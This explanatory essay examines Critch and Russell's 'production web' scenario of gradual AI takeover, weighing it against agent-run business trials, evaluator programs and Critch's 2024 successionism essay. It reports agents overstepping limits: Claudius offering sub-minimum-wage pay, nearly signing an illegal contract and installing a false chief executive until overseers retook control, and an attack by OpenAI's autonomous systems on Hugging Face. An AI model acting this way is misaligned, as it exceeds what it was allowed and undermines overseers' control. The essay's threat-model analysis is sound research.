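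For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, a company that sets up AI-run businesses as experiments, switched to newer models and better tools. Claudius could now track its customers, see what it had paid for its stock and compare suppliers online. Two other AI agents joined it: Clothius, which designed merchandise, and a chief executive named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval was needed for financial decisions. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

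The automated chief executive probably deserves little of the credit. After its arrival, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, both of which gave up the full price of a sale. It rejected more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. The two agents sometimes had long exchanges at night about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic points out that both ran on the same underlying model, so the chief executive shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

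The shop improved more when the researchers made Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a customer. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the promises became realistic. This result fits poorly with the production-web story, in which competition rewards firms that remove checks and act faster. However, the check was automated, and the shop had no faster rival to take its customers.

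People also rescued the agents repeatedly. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Claudius tried to recruit a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. After a muddled vote, it announced that an employee called Mihir had become the real chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control. Claudius also had no direct way to pay suppliers, to ensure that it always checked with a person before buying anything.

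### A shop with human staff

In 2026 Andon Labs moved closer to the story's "management assistant" by putting an AI agent called Luna, which also runs on Claude, in charge of people. The company signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave Luna a credit card and the job of opening a store.

Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes reporters from SFGate and IEEE Spectrum, describes the store in September. Luna had started with $100,000 and had $60,000 left after about five months. At that rate, the money would run out about a year after opening, with two years left on the lease. Sales were far below the cost of running the AI. A visitor who wanted a bottle of soda had to order it from Luna by telephone, even though a human clerk was at the counter.

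The clerk, Felix Carson, said it was almost as if he ran the store himself alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's instructions when following them would have left the sales floor unattended. Luna also kept asking him to pick up a loose coaster, which was actually an electrical cover built into the floor. He still thought Luna was a decent manager, particularly when staff needed time off.

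In August, Luna, an AI store manager, recommended firing an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, called this an early glimpse of having an AI boss. Luna had written a policy that covered the case but had forgotten it and had to be reminded, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, reported that Luna warned the employee repeatedly before recommending dismissal, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna did a recognizable part of a manager's job, but needed more help than an employer would probably accept from a human manager.

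### Agents that own the whole business

Skyfall AI has the most encouraging results. Its founders first tested their system on the video game RollerCoaster Tycoon. They then offered up to $1 million to buy a small software or online retail business, where the AI would take over pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations as people gradually withdrew. By November the system, Steve-001, was running three businesses that Skyfall had bought. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that monthly revenue at one had grown by 127.7%, but revenue at another was still 3% below its level at purchase.

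A percentage like that is hard to interpret without the starting amount. A business that took in $1,000 a month would now take in $2,277, which might not pay for the advertising behind it. The figure also measures revenue, not profit, and nobody ran a similar set of businesses under human managers for comparison. Still, if Steve-001 keeps raising revenue without raising costs as much, it would match the story better than anything in San Francisco's lunchrooms and shops, because other owners would have a reason to copy it.

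Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, removed human help altogether. AI models invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the first results, published on 5 December. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, three of the strongest public models, each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a payment system, email, web hosting and a browser, and the model could create more agents to help. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours, easy refunds and a product that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

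All 15 businesses lost money. One called Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs made two and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but came first, with an average loss of $89 per business, mainly because it spent so little.

This trial is a harsh test of whether agents can run a company, because few people would make a profit within a few days of starting one. It also had no human entrants for comparison. It is better evidence that agents can set up a business, including its website, bank account and advertising, than of how they would manage one for a year.

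In the production-web story, firms must automate management because automated rivals undercut them. So far that pressure is hard to find. Luna's store doesn't threaten the shop next door, and an owner who looked at these trials would have good reason to keep a human manager and give them some software. The pressure is easier to see in engineering, where Google's rapid releases have strengthened its position against OpenAI and Anthropic. Pressure to automate management could catch up quickly, since that competition also produces the models used in the trials. Project Vend's shop lost money in its first phase, but within months better models, tools and procedures had mostly ended the losses in its second.

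### Whether automated firms choose one another

The production web forms only if automated companies come to trade mainly with one another. An automated steelworks that buys from human-run mines and sells to human-run builders still depends on people for its supplies and sales.

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market from 2025, comes closest to testing the preference for automated partners in *TASRA*. AI agents shopping for customers dealt with AI agents selling for businesses. The shopping agents strongly favored the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. This bias resembles the preference that *TASRA* describes.

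But Critch and Russell's companies prefer fast partners because waiting costs them money, while the agents in the simulation accepted worse deals out of something like habit. A firm whose purchasing software did this would overpay, and its owners could tell the software to collect several offers before choosing. The habit could start a cluster of fast traders, but competition would work against it.

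The value of speed depends on the deal. Suppose an automated supplier quotes $10,000 for some parts at once, and a human-run supplier takes eight hours to quote $9,700. The buyer should choose the automated supplier only if each hour of waiting costs more than $37.50. A factory whose production line has stopped would pay the extra $300, but a steelmaker ordering ore for the coming year would not, since eight hours makes no difference when the ore may spend weeks at sea. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses a steelmaker buying ore to show how automated firms would cluster, but this is one of the less favorable cases for the argument. Over thousands of small orders, though, the hours would add up, and the buyer would also have to pay staff to answer slow suppliers.

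The real trials involved little trade between firms. Claudius, Clothius and Seymour Cash talked to one another constantly, but they were parts of one business. The 15 new businesses sold through websites, and the ban on unsolicited messages kept them from writing to other companies to win orders. GPT-6.2 Astra also refused to accept websites' terms of service, which makes it much harder for a company to buy from others. In Luna's store, the visitor could have bought the soda faster from the clerk than from the automated seller.

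An experiment could test whether a company's purchasing agent prefers automated suppliers or just fast ones. Researchers could offer it four suppliers of equal quality, two run by software and two run by people, with one fast and one slow supplier in each pair. If the agent chose the two fast suppliers equally often, human-run firms could stay in business by answering quickly, perhaps with software that drafts their quotes. If it preferred software even at equal speed, human-run firms would find it harder to break into the story's closed circle of automated companies.

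### The missing mines and power stations

None of these agents digs ore, generates electricity or builds anything large. All the industries in Critch and Russell's circle still employ large numbers of people. Even the shops depended on people, who delivered the goods and stacked the shelves in Project Vend. Clothius found it easier to make a profit on engraved cubes after Andon Labs, not an agent, bought a laser etching machine.

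The AI industry depends on the physical economy more than most industries do. Alphabet's $205 billion will go largely into data centers and the equipment inside them, which means buying chips, cables, concrete and cooling from companies that employ people. So money is already flowing toward machines that serve other machines, as in the story, but much of it still goes to people along the way.

A closed loop is also an unusually strict condition, because one job that still needs people can keep it open. Suppose the loop contains 40 essential kinds of physical work, and each has a 95% chance of running without people by some date. If the chances were independent, the probability of all 40 doing so would be 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. At 99% each, it would be about 67%. The chances aren't independent, since a robot that could repair a pump in a mine could probably repair one in a power station, so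 a single advance might close many gaps. Even so, an economy could look almost fully automated for a long time without being self-sufficient.

Self-sufficiency also has to last. A group of automated factories could run for three months on spare parts that people had made and then stop. The group would meet the definition of a production web only if it could make or buy every replacement without people, including replacements for the machines that make the parts. No experiment with language models comes close to testing this, and improvement in how well agents run shops would not be evidence of it.

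### How hard the agents are to stop

The existing agents are easy to stop. Project Vend's overseers took the business back from the false chief executive, and Seymour Cash canceled the onion contract as soon as someone explained the law. Andon Labs could close Luna's store at any time, and its customers could buy their board games elsewhere.

That doesn't count against the story, because its companies become hard to stop only once people depend on them, and nobody depends on Luna. An agent that got around its owner's controls in a trial wouldn't confirm the story's final step either, because it would show a security failure in one system, not a society that depends too heavily on its suppliers to turn them off.

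The comparison with oil in *TASRA* suggests that an industry's ability to block regulation would be an earlier sign. Critch and Russell say oil companies are hard to regulate because the industry has interfered with regulation in many countries, and that the same was true of tobacco for many years. Neither industry needed a closed loop or machines that resist a shutdown. If AI companies could regularly block rules that most voters and legislators wanted, that part of the story would be under way while the companies still had plenty of human employees. It would be weak evidence for the rest of the story, since tobacco companies interfered with regulation but still depended on customers.

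### Observations that would count against the story

The story has no dates, so its defenders can answer almost any disappointing result with "not yet". To test it, people would have to say in advance what they expect to see.

The share of changes that people guide, 88% at Google, is a good candidate for testing the story. If competition removes human checks, that share should fall as models improve, and fastest at the companies under most competitive pressure. It would be strong evidence against the story's second step if, in 2029, models were far better, people still guided more than 80% of changes at the leading laboratories, and a rival that had dropped its checks had gained nothing by it. A fall to 20% would fit the story, but it could also happen because the software had earned people's trust, so this test could weaken the story more than it could confirm it.

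The most direct counterexample would be a firm that keeps human checks and still prospers while selling something customers choose mainly on price. If a steel company kept human purchasing managers for ten years and held its market share against automated competitors, that would be strong evidence against Critch and Russell's story, in which idealistic holdouts quickly go out of business. Google is a weaker example, since it kept people involved in most code changes and still gained on its competitors. But those competitors may keep people involved to a similar degree, so the competition the story describes between automated firms and holdouts has not yet happened.

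Trade records could provide evidence on whether automated firms are forming a closed circle. If they are, they should buy a growing share of their supplies from other automated firms, and more than the number of such firms would predict. If a fifth of suppliers were automated and automated buyers placed about a fifth of their orders with them, the buyers would be showing no preference. A share of two-thirds would be a warning, even if people still worked in every mine.

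A company could test for the story's last step, dependence on AI, by switching off its AI systems for a day, then a week, to see whether its staff can keep essential services going. As dependence grew, the time before something important failed would get shorter. If electricity and food companies automated heavily but that time stayed long because they had kept trained people and manual controls, the story's ending would become much less likely, even if all the earlier steps had come true.

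## How the remedies changed, and the author's 2024 revision

In 2021 Critch offered a direction for research in place of a plan. He hoped that specialists in mechanism design and many-agent systems would find ways to ease competitive pressure. Two years later, he and Russell proposed institutions. Their discussion of the production web in *TASRA* ends with three problems to solve:

- **Regulation:** governments will eventually need to regulate algorithms, and how they interact with people, the way they regulate food and drugs.
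- **Oversight:** one or more institutions will need to watch the worldwide behavior of algorithms, "the algorithmic economy", and judge whether people can still shut it down or redirect it.
- **Technical analysis:** researchers will need a new discipline to classify algorithms and model the social setting in which they run.

By October 2024, Critch was putting most of his own working time into something else, a business meant to keep the economy serving people.

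### Testing algorithms like food

Critch and Russell use lead as an example from food regulation. Small amounts in food can slowly damage mental health, even though nobody would notice the lead in any one meal. The US Food and Drug Administration protects people by classifying and testing products and by requiring grocery stores and pharmacies to keep legible records. In 2023 no American agency did the same for algorithms. Technology companies mostly followed their own policies, and the federal standards then being prepared were only suggestions.

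The comparison suits the email helper from Story 3a, since no single anxious explanation does much harm, but it suits the production web less well. A drug that is safe for each patient is usually safe for a whole country. Management software could pass every test at every company and still help a production web form, because the danger comes from how the companies deal with one another. Critch and Russell accept this, writing that no individual company might be responsible for preventing a harmful global pattern, or even able to notice it, and so they treat oversight as a separate problem.

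### Reports on computing

They propose that companies file auditable reports on their use of computing and communications, as they already do for money and controlled substances. Heavy use of computing alone could trigger oversight. They cite testimony to the US Senate in April 2023 by Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND. Matheny wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large AI projects, with thresholds such as 1,000 AI chips in a cluster, 10²⁷ bit operations in a training run and 100 billion parameters in a model.

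The US briefly had a rule of this kind. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same act to require reports on very large training runs and computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a company to notify the European Commission when it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations.

Such thresholds are good at finding a single enormous project but poor at finding a production web. If 10,000 companies each ran their management software on 200 chips, they would use two million chips in total, but none would reach Matheny's threshold of 1,000. Critch and Russell therefore want someone to see the companies' activity as a whole. They leave open whether that should be the public, government agencies, an international organization or a professional standards body. The choice is awkward because a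 public map of essential suppliers would help saboteurs, while the value of a secret one would depend on the quality of the agency that held it.

### A diagram of who supplies whom

Critch and Russell suggest describing algorithms for regulators with something like the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams that software engineers use to show a system's parts and how they exchange information with each other and with people. A diagram of the email helper would have an arrow to the training process from "user sends the draft" but none from "user feels worse", so an inspector could see the flaw without reading any code.

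Critch and Russell also imagine a diagram of the world economy, in which the production web would appear as one part. They don't say how an overseer would find that part. An overseer could find it by starting with every fully automated company, removing any that needs something no remaining company supplies, and repeating this until there are none left to remove. Any companies that remain can supply one another without people.

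Suppose that a mine, a smelter, a power company and a robot maker are all automated, but people still run the only chip factory. An overseer checking for a production web removes the robot maker because it needs chips, then the mine because it needs robots, the smelter because it needs ore, and the power company because it needs metal, which leaves no companies. If the chip factory then automates and needs only metal, power and robots, the overseer removes nothing, and all five companies form a production web. An overseer who waited for a web to appear would therefore get no warning, so it would be better to track how many more companies would have to automate to complete one.

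Even with a perfect diagram, people would still have to decide when to act on it. Critch and Russell want the new discipline to combine control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory, partly because deciding that the world is on a harmful path requires value judgments.

Their discussion of war also suggests that a deal between two parties with different beliefs can look good to both and still turn out badly for one of them, as a bet does. Suppose one country puts the chance that the production web will turn harmful at 10% and another puts it at 60%. They might easily agree to shut it down if the world's farmland shrinks by a set amount, because the first country expects never to have to keep the promise. If it does shrink by that much, that country will feel cheated and may refuse. Critch and Russell say that the only way to remove this problem is to remove the difference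 in beliefs, which is a good argument for measurements that both countries trust.

### The audit of X-corp

The audit in Story 4, "Harmful A/B Testing", fails because it lacks such measurements. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of its product to different users and keeps the version that does better. X-corp, the company in the story, has automated this process, and its system has learned to gain users by making them create problems for one another. When a worried employee brings in a nonprofit auditor, no regulation requires the system to be intelligible, and opponents of the audit argue that no technology could make it so. The auditors find no conclusive evidence of wrongdoing, and X-corp treats this as a clean result.

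Critch and Russell conclude that companies with many users should have to keep accounts of how they affect those users' well-being, and that developers should build systems people can interpret. They cite work by Lesia Semenova and Cynthia Rudin suggesting that interpretable systems may lose very little performance.

The first lesson seems more promising than the second, because the auditors could have caught X-corp without understanding its system. Doctors prescribed aspirin and saw its effects for decades before anyone knew how it worked. X-corp already gives different versions to different users, so the auditors could have asked both groups how they were doing. But users with the harmful version cause trouble for friends who have the harmless one, so both groups might look equally unhappy. Giving everyone in a city the same version, and varying it between cities, would mostly avoid this,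 but it would require X-corp's cooperation or a law that compelled it, and the story has neither.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same month. Altman did so after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The evaluator Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have caught this problem, which arose much earlier in development.

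Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners. It cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

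OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will have six weeks and that their access is not "employee-like". They accept no payment from OpenAI. They can read models' raw reasoning, but they may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

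Anthropic's results so far differ from X-corp's clean audit. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An auditor in Story 4 who had similar doubts had no way to make them affect the outcome.

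The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. X-corp's system was opaque to its auditors, whereas much of Anthropic's evidence is hidden only from the public. The contrast is partial, because METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

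The evaluators can at least tell readers what is missing. METR could disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms, which bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Under rules like these, X-corp could not have presented an inconclusive evaluation as one that found no problems.

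The worried employee in Story 4 might have had a harder time at OpenAI, though. NPR reports that if an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

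These evaluators also mostly study a different danger from the one X-corp poses. Apollo Research studies whether models work against their developers, but X-corp's testing system does exactly what X-corp rewards. Transluce's work is closer to X-corp's danger because it will review OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation. METR's study of accelerating research is relevant to the step in the production-web story where software improves other software. But nobody in these programs is studying trade among automated companies, so they make no progress on the oversight problem Critch and Russell described in 2023.

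Both programs are also voluntary. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there was no settled way to pay for independent evaluation, and EconoTimes reports that Anthropic planned to propose a role for governments by 15 December. The programs may have an effect that outlasts them, because OpenAI's board committee on safety will receive Transluce's findings without redactions. A company whose board has read a warning can hardly claim later that it didn't foresee the harm, so under the 2023 tree a resulting harm would count as willful indifference.

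### Industrial dehumanization

In his October 2024 essay *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch renamed the danger in the production-web story "industrial dehumanization". By this he meant the gradual automation of enough industries to sustain an economy without people, leading to human extinction.

He divides industries into two groups. The machine economy contains those needed to make and maintain machines, such as mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy contains those that serve people but not machines: healthcare, agriculture, education, entertainment and care for the environment. He expects the machine economy to flourish while the human economy languishes. The dependence between them is one-sided, because a hospital needs electricity and steel, but a steelworks with no human workers doesn't need a hospital.

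Critch thought artificial general intelligence would most likely arrive before the end of 2029. He gave humanity about a 35% chance of losing control of one of the first such systems and then dying out, with 28 of those 35 percentage points falling before 2030. He gave a further 50% chance of extinction by the gradual route. He placed 40 of those points between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050. This left about a 15% chance of survival.

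His estimate for the gradual route had barely changed since May 2023, but his estimate for sudden loss of control had risen by at least ten percentage points.

Critch's 2024 odds explain why he spent only a day or a day and a half each week on the control problem, although he considered it more urgent. If humanity survives the control problem, its chance of dying by the gradual route is 50 out of 65, or about 77%. If researchers solved the control problem completely and that 77% stayed the same, the chance of survival would rise from 15% to 23%. Removing only the gradual route would raise it to 65%. This comparison depends on the two dangers being separate, though some work on control might well help with both. It also depends on Critch's odds, which are personal judgments.

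### People who accept replacement

The essay's main addition is a cause that the earlier stories lacked. Critch expects between 1% and 10% of people to willingly tolerate the dehumanization of the economy, and to gain power from doing so until they too die and machines replace them. He calls their attitude "successionism", which means foreseeing and accepting that AI will bring about human extinction within our lifetimes.

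People can arrive at this attitude in several ways. Some care more about their own goals, or their group's, than about what happens to everyone else. Some focus on a short-term aim and ignore the consequences. Others think humanity deserves punishment for what it has done to other species and cultures. Critch has also met people who would sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future, and people who regard AI systems as humanity's children and see nothing wrong with them taking over. He suspects that romantic relationships with AI could make such a sacrifice seem beautiful. People with these different motives could work together without ever saying what their own motives were.

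His evidence comes from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, from which he estimates that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel all right about causing human extinction in the service of other goals. This is weak evidence for a forecast about the world economy, because people who discuss extinction with Critch are not a random sample of developers, and saying that humanity should make way for something better is very different from building a company to bring it about. A small share could still matter if it included people who ran large laboratories.

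Successionism repairs a weak point in the 2021 stories. Christiano had argued that software loyal to a company's shareholders would protect the food and oxygen they needed. Critch answered in 2024 that some owners won't ask it to. Their AI may be perfectly "aligned" in the sense that it obeys them, but they care little about humanity and perhaps not much about their own survival. The essay describes the motives of the ruthless subculture from his 2021 comments and estimates its size, but it doesn't answer Christiano's question about why such people would outcompete owners who wanted to live.

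### From Type 1 toward Type 4

In the original story, which is Type 1 (diffusion of responsibility), nobody wants the ending, and nobody sees it coming until late. In the 2024 version, some people see it coming and carry on, which fits the tree's description of Type 4 (willful indifference).

The story stays in Type 1 as long as the successionists are scattered. The tree's first question is whether the technology's creators are unified, and thousands of people in competing firms who share an attitude are not a unified group. But a social movement can count as one. If successionists formed a movement that built most of the technology, or ran the single laboratory that supplied it, they would expect a major impact and a serious risk, so the type would depend on whether they intended harm. It would be Type 4 if they merely put profit or progress first. If they wanted to punish humanity, it would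 be Type 5, criminal weaponization, or Type 6 if they acted for a government.

Shortsighted people are harder to classify. Critch defines successionism as foreseeing extinction and accepting it, but he also includes people so focused on a near-term goal that they may never think about what follows. An executive like that might not expect a substantial risk. If so, the harm would be Type 3 (worse than expected), and the executive would fit the tree's description of an honest mistake better than Critch's definition of a successionist.

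The revision therefore moves the story toward Type 4 without making it a clear case of that type, which affects what might help. If nobody wants the outcome, people mainly need a way to coordinate. If some people accept it, a treaty or a warning won't be enough, because they will continue despite the warning. *TASRA* already addresses that case, saying that a company that profits from a harmful strategy is unlikely to reform without some chance of exposure or outside intervention.

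### Industries that need living customers

Critch lists three ways to resist successionism: social movements that celebrate humanity, laws that require people to take part in industry, and businesses that strengthen the human economy. He concentrates on the third because he thinks others neglect it. He argues that ChatGPT did more than all the earlier reports combined to make policymakers take AI seriously, because using a product convinces people in a way that reading an argument doesn't.

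Critch's first choice is healthcare. He argues that it does people good whatever happens later, and that it forces developers to work out what caring for someone means when that person also has a right to refuse. He also thinks it is unlikely to alarm a rival country, whereas great advances in education or entertainment might look like propaganda. Critch has a stake in this choice because he co-founded HealthcareAgents.com, a start-up that uses AI to research patients' health questions and help them prepare for appointments.

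Critch's broader aim is "regulatory capture on the part of humanity", with people as the special interest. This nearly reverses the 2023 argument, in which he and Russell used oil and tobacco companies' interference with regulation as a warning about what an AI industry might do. Now he wants hospitals, farms and schools to become rich enough to lobby too. This is more realistic than waiting for a neutral global overseer, but less neutral.

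The plan would restore one of the incentives that had disappeared by the last step of the 2023 summary, because a healthcare company needs living customers even if it employs no people. But it needs customers who can pay, and people who have lost their wages can't. Unless governments or owners keep paying for patients, the industry could shrink along with the number of people it serves. Critch's remedy therefore depends on some form of redistribution that his essay doesn't describe.

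### Whether the slow route would get its chance

Commenters on the essay raised two main objections. One was that the slow route might be redundant. Technology powerful enough for people to lose control of it could probably kill everyone quickly, so if the control problem were solved, a deliberate attack or an accident seemed more likely than industrial decline to cause extinction. Critch agreed about extinctions that finish within a decade. He said that his 50% covers deaths as late as 2050, and that if a loss of control led to industrial dehumanization, he would count that outcome in the 35%.

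That reply explains the arithmetic but doesn't answer the objection. His figures for the two routes and for survival add up to 100%, so they give no probability to a terrorist group or government using obedient AI to kill everyone in a week. The 50% includes armed conflict, but as one way for the gradual process to end. Anyone who thinks a sudden deliberate attack is a serious possibility would have to lower one of his three figures, most obviously the 50%.

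The other objection was that human industries couldn't keep their position. One commenter asked how people could maintain regulatory capture with no economic, political or military power behind it. Critch replied that they couldn't, and that survival requires keeping some of that power, almost by definition. In healthcare, people still have influence because they are the final customers. Another commenter argued that machines grow so much more easily that anything serving only people would soon be tiny by comparison.

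An invented example shows how both could be right. Suppose the two economies start at the same size, and the human one grows by 5% a year while the machine one grows by 30%. After 20 years the human economy is about 2.7 times as large and people have better hospitals than ever, but it makes up only 1.4% of the total. People are doing well if survival depends on having enough food and medicine, but they are in serious trouble if it depends on outbidding or outvoting the machine economy for land and water. Critch wants human industries to keep pace with the machines, which suggests he has the second situation in mind. Better healthcare products alone seem unlikely to close a gap of that size.

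A third comment addressed the premise about successionists. The commenter argued that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction, so the problem may be that they don't agree that extinction is coming or on which policies would prevent it. The commenter thought AI tools that help people reason could bring some of that agreement, particularly if the slow route leaves years in which to use them. If this is right, then even if 10% of developers are successionists, the most useful thing to build might be the 2023 remedy, a trusted account of which companies supply which and whether people can still turn them off.
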